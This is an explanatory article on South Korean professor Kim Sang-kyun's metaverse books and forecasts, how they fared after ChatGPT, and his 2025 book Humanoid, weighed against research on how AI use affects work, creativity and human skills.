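# Kim Sang-kyun on generative AI and ChatGPT in Korean media

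## Who Kim Sang-kyun is and what Kim argued about the metaverse

Kim Sang-kyun (김상균) is a South Korean professor who writes about games, learning and digital technology. Kim reached general readers with three books, published between December 2020 and March 2022, on the metaverse, the digital spaces where people meet, work, trade and play. Since then Kim has also commented on generative AI. English-language sources spell the name in several ways, including Kim Sang-gyun and Sangkyun Kim.

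Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or code on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, let anyone type a question in ordinary language into a chat window and get a written reply. All three metaverse books came out before then, so anything Kim wrote in them about AI concerns an earlier generation of the technology.

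### Career and books

Kim first trained as an engineer, with a bachelor's degree in control and instrumentation engineering from Chung-Ang University and a master's in industrial engineering from Yonsei University in Seoul, then earned a doctorate in cognitive science at Yonsei, according to the author biography in *Gamification in Learning and Education* (2017), a textbook by Kim, Song and colleagues. Kim's main research subject before the metaverse was gamification, the use of game elements such as points, levels or quests outside games, for instance in a classroom or an office. When the textbook was published, Kim was professor of systems and management engineering at Kangwon National University in Chuncheon and had chaired the game literacy division of the Korea Game Society. A year later, in *Patterns Among 754 Gamification Cases*, Park and Kim looked for regularities in how designers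 apply game elements to other fields.

Kim appears to have moved to Kyung Hee University around 2022, though the date is uncertain because address lines in journals can lag behind a change of job. *Identifying World Types to Deliver Gameful Experiences for Sustainable Learning in the Metaverse* (Park and Kim, 2022), from early that year, lists Kim's address as Kangwon's Department of Industrial Engineering. Another 2022 paper by Park and Kim lists the Graduate School of Business at Kyung Hee. The first paper also connects the two halves of Kim's career by applying Kim's older question, how to make learning feel like play, to the metaverse.

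The first of the three popular books, *Metaverse*, came out on 18 December 2020. *Metaverse: New Opportunities* followed in June 2021. Kim wrote it with Shin Byeong-ho, an investor who uses the pen name Bengal Tiger, and much of it is a guide to the companies that might profit. *Metaverse 2*, published in March 2022, is a book of forecasts.

The publisher of *Metaverse: New Opportunities* credits Kim with creating the metaverse craze, and the publisher of *Metaverse 2* calls the 2020 volume the first Korean book on the subject and says it has had one million readers. Both claims are sales copy, and the second counts readers rather than copies sold. In *Explication and Rational Conceptualization of Metaverse*, Song and Jeong (2021) instead trace the word to Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash* and its revival to two American companies. The chipmaker Nvidia presented its Omniverse design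 platform in autumn 2020 and described the metaverse as a second internet, and the games company Roblox used the word for its own service when it went public. Even the publisher's description of *Metaverse* opens with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announcing at a conference in October 2020 that the era of the metaverse was coming. Kim's book reached Korean shops about two months later. It may well have done a great deal to spread the idea in Korea, but the idea was already spreading before the book came out.

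### A digital Earth

In *Metaverse* (2020), Kim defines the metaverse broadly, as the "digital Earth", a new world inside smartphones, computers and the internet. Kim contrasts it with the "analog Earth", the material world where our bodies live, and says that more and more of our lives takes place on the digital Earth. Kim derives the word "metaverse" from *meta*, for transcendence and virtuality, and *universe*, and explains it as a virtual world that transcends reality.

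By this definition, online games, social media and online maps all count as part of the metaverse, even without a headset or a three-dimensional landscape. Someone who posts holiday pictures, orders dinner through an app or follows a route on a phone is already spending time on the digital Earth. The publisher lists the same services in its description and tells readers that they already experience the metaverse every day, even if they don't know the word well.

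Kim divides the metaverse into four kinds: augmented reality, lifelogging, mirror worlds and virtual worlds. Each has its own chapter in the 2020 book. In *Del "Being Digital" a "El metaverso. Un viaje hacia la Tierra digital"*, a review of the Spanish edition, Puig Borràs (2022) found the same four kinds. Kim also expresses each kind as a short formula.

Augmented reality lays virtual images over real surroundings. Kim's formula for it is the real world plus fantasy plus convenience. One Korean example is Snow, a camera app that draws animal ears or make-up onto the user's face. Lifelogging means recording one's life and sharing the record. Kim's formula for this is the real me, minus the me I do not want to show, plus an ideal me. Cyworld, the Korean social network on which millions decorated personal pages in the 2000s, is an example of lifelogging, and Kim discusses it as the service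 that lost out to Facebook and YouTube.

A mirror world copies something that exists and makes it more useful. Kim's formula for it is the real world plus efficiency plus scalability. Online maps are the clearest example. Kim's Korean example is Baedal Minjok, a food delivery app, which Kim describes as a restaurant that does no cooking. The kitchens are real, and the app lets customers compare and order from all of them on one screen. Finally, in virtual worlds, the makers invent the place, period, characters and social rules rather than copying something that exists. Kim's formula for these is a new world plus communication plus play. Most of Kim's examples of virtual worlds are foreign-made games, but one of them, *League of Legends*, has for years been among the most popular games in Korean internet cafés.

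Song and Jeong credit the division to the Acceleration Studies Foundation, an American futures group, which set out the four scenarios in 2007 along two axes. One axis separates technologies that add something to the physical world from those that simulate a world. The other separates technologies that deal with the user's identity and actions from those that deal with the surroundings. Lifelogging, for example, adds to the physical world and is about the user, while a mirror world simulates and is about the surroundings.

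Song and Jeong criticized this way of explaining the metaverse, and complained that the Korean press and industry were debating the subject before anyone had clarified the concept. Kim's book gives some grounds for the complaint. It discusses Zepeto, a Korean app in which users build an avatar (a figure that stands for them), in the chapter on augmented reality, although people also use the app to meet in invented 3D spaces, which would make it a virtual world. A larger problem is that the definition is so wide that Kim's argument about humanity moving to the digital Earth predicts very little. Kim writes in one heading that 94.9% of Koreans are immigrants to the "Kakao Universe", named after the company behind the country's dominant messaging app. If using a messaging app counts as emigrating, the move is already largely complete. The definition is more useful as a reminder of how much of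 ordinary life already happens through screens.

According to the publisher of *Metaverse: New Opportunities*, Kim likens the metaverse to a lens through which people can see their lives and society in a new way. Seen this way, a delivery app and an online game share a feature that a list of industries would not show, which is that people act through a digital stand-in under rules written by a company. Kim and Shin make a much stronger claim in the same book, comparing the metaverse to the spices that sent European ships around the world. One chapter heading ranks the metaverse above the smartphone, describing the phone as only a revolution and the metaverse as a new civilization.

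### Why people go there, and what worried Kim

Kim's explanation for the appeal of these worlds is mostly psychological and draws a good deal on the earlier work on games. Kim expects new metaverses to keep appearing as long as people like to play. Failure is also less serious in these worlds than a bad grade or a botched project is in real life. Players can try again, and Kim thinks this makes people more willing to take on something hard. Puig Borràs reports a related argument that people visit virtual worlds for exploration, communication and achievement, which they cannot get enough of in ordinary life.

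The same psychology has a downside. Kim writes that people on social media enjoy expecting a response and then getting one, and that this cycle has no natural end because the brain's reward system never signals satiety. Kim allows that a tired or unhappy person may take a break in the metaverse, but warns against using it to forget reality altogether. Kim also expects online classes to spread because they are efficient and easy to extend to more students, but holds that some learning has to happen face to face.

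Kim argues that a person's true self is the sum of the versions they show in all these places. The student who is shy in the auditorium, frank in an open chat room and kind to a stranger in YouTube comments is one person. In the book's epilogue, Kim cites the story of the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who dreamed of being a butterfly and on waking wondered which of the two was the dreamer. Kim concludes from it that the self in the metaverse and the self outside it affect each other and live as one.

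A closing chapter, under the heading that the metaverse is not paradise, covers aggression, inequality and the power of companies such as Amazon. Puig Borràs highlights two of its concerns: users usually don't own the data they generate, and people may become unable to tell the metaverse from reality. Kim raises these problems but leaves others to solve them. The chapter before it is much more cheerful and consists of business ideas for Korean companies, including a Roblox palace for the ice-cream maker Binggrae.

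### The world of 2032

*Metaverse 2* moves from describing the present to forecasting the next ten years, to about March 2032. The publisher promises that by then everything will have changed for individuals, businesses and nations. Kim's own passages are more specific, and some can be checked.

Kim's clearest forecast concerns hardware. In *Metaverse 2*, Kim (2022) tells readers who feel lost to remember one thing: augmented reality glasses, which project digital images over what the wearer sees, will replace smartphones. Phones and virtual reality headsets would survive as secondary devices. Sales figures and surveys of daily use can show whether the forecast is right. It fits a three-stage scheme that the publisher attributes to Kim, in which people enter the metaverse first through ordinary screens, then through glasses and headsets, and finally through a direct connection between brain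 and computer.

Kim predicts that individuals will have several avatars and that their age, sex, race and looks will no longer matter much. A fifty-year-old might perform hip-hop as an idol in their twenties, and a teenager might run a business as a manager in their fifties. If a profile picture counts as an avatar, this was already true when Kim predicted it. If the prediction means that large numbers of people will hold jobs or public careers under an invented body, it is a bold claim. *Next Metaverse* (2025), a forum report from Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, gives reason to doubt that claim, since its panelists no longer saw the metaverse as a consumer service built around avatars.

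Kim's business forecasts cover fifteen industries. Kim expects neighbourhood estate agents to disappear, carmakers to become sellers of goods and services, and classroom power to shift from teachers to learners, who can move around and ask questions in a virtual room as freely as the teacher. The forecast about estate agents is easy to test, because Korea licenses and counts them.

Kim makes fewer measurable predictions about states. According to the publisher's summary, people will come to regard a metaverse platform as a kind of homeland, and the groups that run the platforms will gain influence as a result. The national forecast that matters most to Kim is about Korea's place in the world economy. Kim writes that American companies led the internet and smartphone era for twenty years, and that Korea should not settle for following quickly behind them again. Kim pictures Korean companies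 becoming giants of the world market through the metaverse by 2032. The words "through the metaverse" are important because Samsung was already a giant. Early in the book, Kim separates exploratory forecasting, which in futures research means following present trends forward, from normative forecasting, which starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there. The passage on Korean companies is partly a wish and reads like normative forecasting.

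AI plays a supporting role in these forecasts. Kim expects software to read users' emotions and recommend films or music to match. A game might give free items to a player who is getting bored and suggest a purchase to one who is enjoying it. Kim asks readers whether this idea fills them with anticipation or fear. Banks and platform operators would pool their data on people's movements and wishes, and AI would use it to create personal financial products. Kim also foresees virtual influencers (computer-made celebrities that could learn from a situation and act partly on their own) and AI characters modelled on real people.

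Kim had been warier in the 2020 book, writing that people created AI in the hope of a better life, but that it could end up set against humans if a few people owned it and used it to control everyone else. Kim advised studying the trouble AI causes inside virtual worlds before rushing to develop and sell it outside them.

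## How Kim connects the metaverse to generative AI

Kim gave AI a larger role in virtual worlds in 2022 than in 2020. In the first book, AI is mostly a danger, but in *Metaverse 2* some of the inhabitants are AIs. Kim opens the part on daily life with "the emergence of a new humanity", and the headings under it cover AI that has gained a body, virtual workers, virtual friends and virtual spouses.

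Kim also expects computer-made influencers to acquire second personas, as real celebrities sometimes do, because their owners could then try something new without damaging the original brand. Other headings concern family and lovers who never disappear after death, and a person someone has secretly cloned.

All three books are about the metaverse, and AI works inside it. In *Metaverse 2*, AI mostly talks, recommends and analyses, and keeps people company in a virtual world that someone else has built. None of the books can show how Kim responded to ChatGPT.

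### The metaverse after November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after *Metaverse 2* came out, and investors soon lost interest in the metaverse. Han Jeong-hun reported in the 2023 article *AI Beyond the Metaverse* that 63 companies mentioned the metaverse on American earnings calls in the first quarter of that year, down from 234 a year earlier. By mid-March, investment in the metaverse had dropped to a quarter of what it was a year earlier, while investors kept funding generative AI. Earnings calls reflect what executives think investors want to hear, so they probably exaggerate how fast people stopped using metaverse products.

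When SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator, closed Ifland, a virtual world for the general public, many people in Korea took it as the end of the metaverse. At the 2025 forum that produced *Next Metaverse*, Lee Seung-hwan, a researcher at the National Assembly Futures Institute, recalled that everyone agreed the metaverse was finished because the pandemic was over, the government's projects had ended, and now SK Telecom had given up.

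The word "metaverse" lost its appeal, but the largest virtual worlds did not see a matching fall in users. Han Sang-yeol, in *Prospects and Implications of Metaverse and AI Co-evolution*, an article for the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), put Roblox's daily users at about 71 million in late 2023 and 97 million in early 2025. Registrations for Zepeto, the Korean avatar app, rose from 300 million in March 2022 to 500 million in October 2024, although that total includes everyone who ever signed up.

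Doubts about the metaverse predated ChatGPT. In the newspaper column *AI will soon get whatever you say*, Suh (2023) recalls the head of an IT company asking two years earlier whether the metaverse was a passing fad. Kim had responded to a similar doubt near the end of *Metaverse 2*, the complaint that Korea was in an uproar over something that left other countries calm: "I would like to see them make a more active fuss." Kim did not want Korea to trail American companies again. That is a reason to move early, but it does not answer the executive's question about whether the metaverse was a fad.

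### The argument at Coex

The industry gathered in mid-June 2023 for Metaverse Expo at Coex, a convention centre in Seoul. Visitors rode virtual roller coasters and boxed with virtual opponents. The largest crowd formed at the booth of Caliverse, a Lotte subsidiary with a highly realistic virtual world. According to Suh, the experts who spoke at the expo all saw potential in combining the metaverse with AI.

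Lee, who then worked at SPRi, made the argument most concretely, saying that generative AI was changing how people make virtual worlds because a user could now create one by typing a description, or turn a flat image into a 3D object. SPRi's *The Metaverse Gets a Generative AI Engine* (2023), published two weeks before the expo, makes the same point and adds that linking to ChatGPT lets users talk with avatars and background characters in games. Kim Ji-hyun, a vice-president at an SK research institute, was more interested in assistants and expected a voice assistant like Jarvis, the AI butler in the *Iron Man* films, to become the most important app in the metaverse.

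Speakers at a metaverse fair had an obvious reason to say that the metaverse had a future. Their technical claims about the supply of virtual worlds have held up well, but the metaverse's problem was weak demand. Suh points out that demand for metaverse content stayed flat even during the pandemic, when people could hardly travel. Making virtual worlds cheaper to build was therefore unlikely to attract many more visitors.

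Hwang (2023), in *The Convergence of Technologies for Future Education*, compared the ChatGPT and metaverse trends to work out what generative AI meant for virtual worlds in education.

### Three ways to read Kim's position

Kim's earlier argument could have developed in at least three ways once generative AI arrived. The simplest is that AI became the tool that builds and populates virtual worlds, which was also Lee's position at Coex. *Metaverse 2* supports the idea of AI populating these worlds, since it describes virtual friends and self-directing influencers, and ChatGPT made such characters much easier to produce. The book offers less support for the idea of building worlds from written requests, although its chapter on art includes the heading "Everyone creates and experiences". A lecture from 2023 or later in which Kim presented generated worlds as places to live and work would confirm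 this reading. A series of talks on AI that never mentioned a shared digital space would be strong evidence against it.

AI may instead have replaced the metaverse as Kim's subject. This is plausible because companies had stopped asking about the metaverse and started asking about ChatGPT, and Kim wrote *Metaverse 2* partly to answer questions from companies and readers. But speakers talk about what audiences ask them about, so a new topic is weak evidence that Kim's views changed. Better evidence would be a passage in which Kim withdrew a forecast or said that AI had made the digital Earth unnecessary. If Kim kept explaining AI through avatars and virtual worlds, AI would not have replaced the metaverse.

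The third possibility is that Kim's writing on the metaverse and AI shares an older theme, that technology extends what people can do. Much of *Metaverse 2* fits this theme. A fifty-year-old performs as a young idol, which would be physically impossible otherwise, and Kim calls the metaverse of 2032 a world where people become what they dream of. But nearly every optimistic book about technology has this theme, so the connection is meaningful only if Kim makes the same specific argument about both technologies. For example, Kim might argue that AI lets people attempt things they would otherwise avoid, as games do by reducing the consequences of failure.

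Kim also forecasts that banks and platform operators will pool their data, and finds the prospect frightening as well as convenient. Pooling the data would increase the companies' abilities more than anyone else's.

Kim's writing up to March 2022 supports the idea of AI as a source of metaverse inhabitants more than it supports the other two ideas. Books from before ChatGPT can't be used to choose between those two.

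### Building an ice-cream palace

The tools Lee described can be applied to one of Kim's business ideas, the Roblox palace for the ice-cream maker Binggrae. In 2020, such a project needed 3D artists to model the building and its contents, programmers to make things move, and writers to write the staff's script.

Building virtual scenery now takes much less work with generative AI. Since 2024, Roblox has offered a tool that turns a typed description into a surface material, such as an overgrown castle wall in neon blue. Its Cube 3D system, from 2025, makes whole objects from text, such as a red buggy with knobby tyres. Han Sang-yeol also describes systems that generate entire spaces. World Labs, an American company, turns a single picture into a 3D world that people can explore, and Google DeepMind's Genie 2 uses text and images to create one that a player moves through with a keyboard and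 mouse. A designer could therefore ask for ten versions of a palace made of melting vanilla and choose one.

The same tools can also make products such as giant ice-cream bars and hats for avatars, and visitors can design their own. Zepeto already gives its creators generative AI for making avatar items. Using AI saves Binggrae money on design, but it raises the question of who owns a hat generated from a customer's description. Han asks the government to clarify the law on copyright and responsibility for such content.

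The palace then needs staff, such as shopkeepers. A shopkeeper that runs on a language model can answer any question in many languages, whereas a scripted one can say only what a writer has approved. Binggrae therefore no longer has to pay for thousands of lines of dialogue. But it must pay for the computing behind each conversation and for a way to stop the shopkeeper from inventing a discount or giving a child wrong information about nuts. The company must still moderate what visitors say to each other and deliver any ice cream it sells.

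None of this gives people a reason to visit a metaverse. At the 2025 forum, Lee said that a technology has to create an experience and that the experience has to lead to a business model. Lee said Ifland failed because it offered little that Roblox, Minecraft and Fortnite did not. Generative AI may make this problem worse, because every competitor can make similar scenery quickly and cheaply, so it is less of an attraction. Adobe's Firefly alone has produced more than 22 billion images, videos and other items.

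Lee's counterexample was Kidstopia, a virtual world from the telecoms company LG Uplus where children learn by talking with AI characters. LG Uplus chose a narrow group of users and a clear purpose, English practice, and membership grew from 500,000 in August 2024 to 1.6 million in April 2025. An audience member at the forum suggested another purpose, letting customers see how furniture would fit, as IKEA does. Binggrae would likewise need to offer something that people want to do and can do better in the palace than on an ordinary shopping page.

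### From avatars to factories

Lee had told the Coex audience about users creating virtual worlds by typing. By 2025, Lee said that the first round of the consumer metaverse was over and that foreign companies had won it. Lee saw more promise in industry and government, and above all in virtual spaces where robots train before they work in real ones.

Han Sang-yeol calls the wider relationship between AI and virtual worlds "co-evolution", meaning that each technology helps the other to develop. AI makes virtual worlds cheaper to build and adapts them to each user. Virtual worlds also allow AI to be trained safely. Nvidia, for example, records the movements of a person wearing a headset, generates a large set of artificial examples from the recordings, and uses them to train humanoid robots. Han notes that simulations still don't capture some real-world conditions, such as differences in friction,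 lighting and weather.

The industrial results are more specific than most claims about the consumer metaverse. In a 2023 trial at a Hyundai Motor pilot plant in Ulsan, the company Shutagen used a virtual copy and AI to teach robots to remove car doors, and cut installation time by 75%. In 2024, the drug maker Chong Kun Dang built a virtual version of its Cheonan factory, which collects temperatures and pressures from the machines every ten seconds and uses AI to predict the quality of a batch. Staff could control the machines through the virtual factory, but drug-safety rules restrict this, so they mostly use it for monitoring and simulation. Hwang Ju-young, a director at the company, told the forum that it was still working toward the results it hoped for.

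Lee illustrated the change with a ride in a driverless taxi in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. The screen looked like an ordinary navigation display, but it showed a live simulation that the car was using to drive. Lee concluded that the metaverse was turning from the main character into the background. Kim's broad definition easily covers this. Kim counted online maps as mirror worlds in 2020, and a map that a car uses to drive is a more powerful one. Kim's picture of people moving to the digital Earth fits less well, because many of the new arrivals in Lee's account are machines.

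### Kim's forecasts in 2026

Nearly half of the ten years in *Metaverse 2* have passed. The forecast that augmented reality glasses will replace smartphones has been right about the direction so far, but the replacement hasn't happened yet. Lee reported that headset sales had fallen since the pandemic and that attention was moving to smart glasses. Meta sells AI glasses with Ray-Ban, and Google has demonstrated a pair that translates speech, gives directions and shows calendar alerts while the phone stays in a pocket. The selling point of both is an AI assistant that sees what the wearer sees, which differs from Kim's idea of glasses as a way into a world of avatars.

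Researchers are also turning toward AI. Kim Jong-won (2026) reported in *KAIST Augmented Reality Research Center to Hold Tenth-Anniversary Symposium* that the centre, at one of Korea's leading science universities, planned to present a next stage of research in which AI understands people's experiences and intentions.

Kim predicted virtual influencers well. In 2025 the Japanese virtual influencer Imma talked live with visitors to a Coach shop in Tokyo and gave them personal styling advice, much like the character Kim had described three years earlier. Kim's forecast of software that reads emotions has come true in part. Metaforest, a Korean counselling service, recognises facial expressions and reproduces them on an avatar, but it does not go nearly as far as a game that detects boredom and responds with a gift. The direct link between brain and computer, the last stage in Kim's scheme,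 is still being researched, including in experiments that use brain signals to change an avatar's expression.

The chapter on manufacturing, "Carrying a factory in your pocket", has held up better than its heading might suggest. Kim expected companies to build and manage factories in the metaverse, and BMW has planned plants in virtual space since 2022.

Kim's hope that Korean companies would become world giants through the metaverse looks the least likely to come true by 2032. The American writer Matthew Ball shared this hope, telling Korean readers that their country could produce a company to surpass Silicon Valley's within ten years. Lee told the forum that Korean operators had failed while Roblox, Minecraft and Fortnite gained users and paid their creators more. Zepeto is a partial exception. Lee now sees no point in another general-purpose platform from Korea, and expects any success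 to come from specialised services like Kidstopia.

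## What Kim says generative AI does to work, creativity and thinking

The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Sang-gyun's Special Lecture on 'The Future of Humanity'* advertised a public lecture on AI that Kim was due to give on 30 August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Seoul district of Dongdaemun had arranged the lecture, titled "The Future of Humanity Entering Artificial Evolution with AI", and the newspaper introduced Kim as a cognitive scientist. The lecture's title suggests that Kim expected AI to change people themselves as well as their tools. The notice appeared before the lecture, so it can't show which abilities Kim had in mind or whether Kim expected them to improve.

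Kim gave a fuller view in *Humanoid*, published on 7 March 2025, which is about what happens when robots with roughly human bodies have advanced AI. The book uses ChatGPT as a point of comparison. One heading refers to the "ChatGPT moment" that Nvidia's Jensen Huang foresees for robots, when a technology that specialists have followed for years suddenly reaches everybody. Kim's claims about work therefore concern machines that can lift and carry as well as talk, and only some of those claims apply to a chatbot.

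The publisher presents Kim as the guest whom broadcasters, large companies, universities and YouTube channels most want to book. This is a promotional claim, but the chapter list does cover questions a general audience might ask, such as whether robots will pay taxes, become pop idols or make people fall in love with them.

### Robots in a world built for people

Kim's main argument for humanoid workers is that an employer could bring them in without rebuilding the workplace. Roads, traffic signals, chairs and musical instruments all suit an average human body. A robot with hands can turn a doorknob, and one of the right size can sit in an ordinary chair and use the tools already there. Kim applies the same reasoning to space stations, where the humanoid Robonaut 2 has already done some repetitive or dangerous jobs in place of astronauts.

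The argument works best for places with many different tasks, such as homes and hospitals. It is weaker where the same task is done all day, because a specialised machine can be faster. The publisher's own example of farm work is a non-humanoid autonomous weeder from Carbon Robotics that clears about 2,500 square metres an hour.

A human shape also matters little for office work. Reports, invoices and customer complaints already reach workers as text on a screen, which a language model can handle. If Kim is right that machines spread more easily when they fit existing surroundings, software should change desk jobs well before humanoids change manual ones.

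Kim leaves open whether AI will replace workers or change their roles. The title of the fourth chapter describes the humanoid as humanity's competitor, partner, slave, ruler and substitute. The third chapter looks at particular occupations. According to one heading, judges are the professionals the public would most like to replace. This preference may be better evidence of how much people trust the courts than of what machines can do, since people can want an impartial machine judge before anyone can build one.

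Kim's passage on priests comes closer to breaking a job into tasks. Religious figures explain doctrine and give advice, but they also comfort people and help them find meaning in life. A language model can already do much of the explaining. Kim asks whether a humanoid whose AI seems all-knowing could take on the whole role, but does not answer. The publisher goes much further, writing that humanoids are replacing people even in religion and citing the robot monks introduced at Japanese temples. This is poor evidence of replacement, because a temple that owns a robot can still send a human to a funeral.

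Kim thinks humanoids could become popular sooner than people expect if AI, batteries and materials improve together, and compares them to cars. In the early 1900s people doubted that cars would spread, because they cost more than horse-drawn carriages and were harder to maintain, yet buying habits changed completely within twenty or thirty years. The comparison is a reasonable warning against judging a technology by its initial price. However, Kim chose a technology that succeeded, and many other inventions stayed expensive and unreliable. Early doubters are sometimes right, as they were about Kim's own forecasts for the metaverse.

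Kim's car example, in which workers had twenty or thirty years to adjust, also fits robots better than chatbots. Manufacturers have to build every humanoid, and someone has to maintain it. ChatGPT ran from the start on computers and phones that people already owned, so workers had far less time to adjust.

Kim attributes European interest in humanoids to labour shortages and high labour costs. The effect on jobs depends partly on which motive applies, because a robot that fills a vacancy adds to the workforce, while one that an employer buys to save on wages displaces a worker. Kim counts Korea among the leading countries in the field and puts the Asia-Pacific region's share of the humanoid market at 42% in 2023, but that figure doesn't show whether labour shortages or labour costs matter more in Korea.

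### When the worker becomes the checker

People who expect AI to change roles rather than remove them often imagine the machine doing the task while a person supervises and steps in when it fails. This only works if the person can still do the task. *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), a short review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues of research on cognitive offloading, describes a case from medicine in which that ability may have declined.

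The case concerns endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. Over the next three months, they had the tool for some examinations but not others, and they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

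Cash and colleagues conclude that the tool may have led to a loss of skill. They compared existing records from two periods, so the patients may have differed between them. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to a prompt on the screen. Either way, a hospital faces a similar practical problem, because the doctors did worse when they had to work without the tool.

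Kim says in another heading that humanoids learn faster than people and replicate what they learn. Once one robot has a skill, its maker can copy it to thousands of others, whereas each new doctor has to practise. If AI takes over the routine cases, trainees lose much of that practice, and it becomes less clear where the next generation of supervisors will come from. Cash and colleagues list refresher training as a possible remedy, but we don't yet know how often workers would need it.

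### Who made the picture?

Kim mentions creativity in only one sentence of the prologue to *Humanoid*, asking what rights and obligations people should grant to humanoids that work beside them, create art, and mimic human emotions and judgement. In this English version, the robots *create* art but only *mimic* emotion. If the Korean wording draws the same contrast, Kim judges art by the product, so a machine's picture can be real art even if the machine feels nothing. One translated sentence is weak evidence for a theory of creativity, but the idea is specific enough to test on an example.

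In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Jason Allen won the digital art category of the Colorado State Fair's art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture made with an image generator. Kim Jae-in, a philosopher who, like Kim Sang-kyun, works at Kyung Hee University, discussed the picture in his talk *Artificial Intelligence as a Philosopher Sees It* at the Global HR Forum in Seoul in November 2023. He used it to open a short history of AI images, and told the audience that generative AI had already begun by the time Allen won, but people hadn't noticed.

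Judged as a product, the picture is creative if viewers find it original and good, and the prize is some evidence that they did. But to judge how much of the creativity was Allen's, we need to know about the process. A person who types one sentence and submits the first result has contributed little beyond the subject. Someone who rejects hundreds of versions and keeps changing the description until the picture matches an idea is working more like a film director, even without painting anything. Both could end up with the same image, and a judge who saw only the image would have to give them the same prize.

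The process also affects the product. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned about a topic with either Google search or an AI tool, then wrote advice for a friend without any technology. Although the AI wrote none of the text, the AI group's advice was shorter and less distinctive, and raters found it less helpful. The AI group had also spent less time learning and felt less ownership of what they knew.

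The researchers attribute this to the fact that people who searched had to open links and combine what they found, while the AI tool did this for its users. The result casts some doubt on the idea that a person can supply the concept and leave the rest to a machine, though it comes from advice to a friend rather than a novel or a painting. Some of what makes writing personal seems to come from the reading and sorting beforehand, which many people would gladly hand over.

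AI can also help people create better work of their own. Cash and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people who emulate AI output, or get AI feedback on their work, can perform better later when working without AI. A painter may learn something from studying generated compositions before starting a canvas, but gets much less practice by submitting one of them.

### What people hand over when they think with AI

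In the prologue, Kim also argues that humanlike machines force us to ask what a human is, because they will soon share our work, our art and what looks like our judgement. This argument relies on an unstated premise that people have understood themselves largely through these activities. It is sound, but it covers only how people see themselves, not what happens to a person's own judgement when a machine supplies the answers.

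The 2023 lecture title comes closer to that subject. AI could bring about an "artificial evolution" of humanity only if people handed mental tasks to it and this caused a lasting change in what they can do by themselves. People clearly do hand mental tasks to AI, but whether this changes their own abilities, and whether the change lasts, depends on which abilities we mean.

Cash and colleagues separate skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, through practice. Basic abilities, such as selective attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), are more general and support all skills. The evidence that offloading harms skills is fairly strong because the mechanism is simple. People acquire and keep skills by practising, and a person who hands over a task doesn't practise it.

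The best test they describe took place in high-school mathematics. Researchers gave students a new concept and divided them into three groups. One practised without AI, one with a tool that would solve the practice problems outright, and one with an AI tutor built to find and fill gaps in students' knowledge. Students with the problem-solving tool did better than the unaided group during practice but worse on a later test that everyone took without AI. Those with the tutor did no worse on the test than the unaided group.

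The tutor result is somewhat good news. It shows that careful design can avoid the damage, but a school would want a tool it had paid for to improve results, not just leave them no worse. The result for the problem-solving tool is more worrying because the practice scores looked so good. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought the class was learning faster.

Kim's most sweeping claim about schools, a heading in *Humanoid*, is in effect that today's education offers no future to children who will live with humanoids. Schools may well need to teach different subjects, but the mathematics experiment is a reason to keep making students work through problems themselves. A student can ask AI for the answer, an explanation of it, or only a hint about where to start, and each request leaves the student a different amount of work. Advising schools to teach children this difference is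 more useful than telling schools they are obsolete.

Researchers agree less about basic abilities. Cash and colleagues expect these to decline less, because decades of research on cognitive training have found that practice improves the trained task but little else. If practice barely improves basic abilities, going without it may do them little harm. But an ability could be hard to improve and still easy to lose, and schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly. Cash and colleagues therefore leave open what years of offloading might do, particularly to young children.

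In *The Influence of AI Based Cognitive Tools on Human Cognition*, a Korean literature review from May 2026, Seok and Lee see both greater risks and greater benefits. They link heavy reliance on AI to attention deficits, memory impairment and weaker higher-level thinking. They also argue that adaptive feedback and personalised learning can help people process information more deeply, and that AI can be used to train cognition directly.

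Part of the disagreement may come from how long the effects last. A student who lets AI summarise a chapter will pay less attention to it and remember less of it, but that doesn't mean the student's capacity to pay attention has shrunk by the next morning. Only lasting damage would contradict Cash and colleagues, and researchers would need to follow people for years to detect it. AI-based training faces the same difficulty as older training programmes, whose gains rarely spread beyond the exercises.

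The two reviews nearly agree on what to do about it. Seok and Lee want people to balance the convenience of automation with deliberate mental effort, and Cash and colleagues advise staying "in the proverbial cognitive loop".

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Kim's lecture title, which is that AI can change people's skills within months. "Evolution" is a misleading word because children don't inherit their parents' loss of skill. A child whose parents never did a sum without AI can still learn arithmetic if someone makes the child practise.

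### Robots that kill, and who answers for them

The dangers Kim writes about in *Humanoid* are mostly physical. Kim warns in one heading that humanoids that kill humans aren't just science fiction, and asks in another whether the end of a humanoid is a death or the destruction of property. The second question has practical consequences. If a humanoid is property, its owner or maker has to answer for the harm it does, but if it has obligations of its own, a possibility Kim considers in the prologue, a company could try to blame the robot.

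The same problem arises with taxes. Kim predicts in a heading that humanoids will eventually pay them just like people, but a robot without property can't pay. Its owner would have to, which makes the idea a tax on companies that use robots. In another heading, Kim imagines a thousand humanoids for every human. It would then matter enormously who owns them, a worry Kim had already raised about AI in 2020.

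The publisher of *Humanoid* sums up the book's concern by noting that traffic lights allowed cars to become part of ordinary life and asking whether society has anything similar ready for humanoids. Kim Jae-in used a related image in 2023, describing today's technology as a vehicle with an accelerator but no brakes or steering wheel, and proposed philosophy as the way to control its speed and direction. The two images call for different remedies, because traffic lights are public rules that apply to every driver, while a manufacturer has to build in brakes and steering. The passages from the book that the publisher released contain no proposal of either kind for generative AI.
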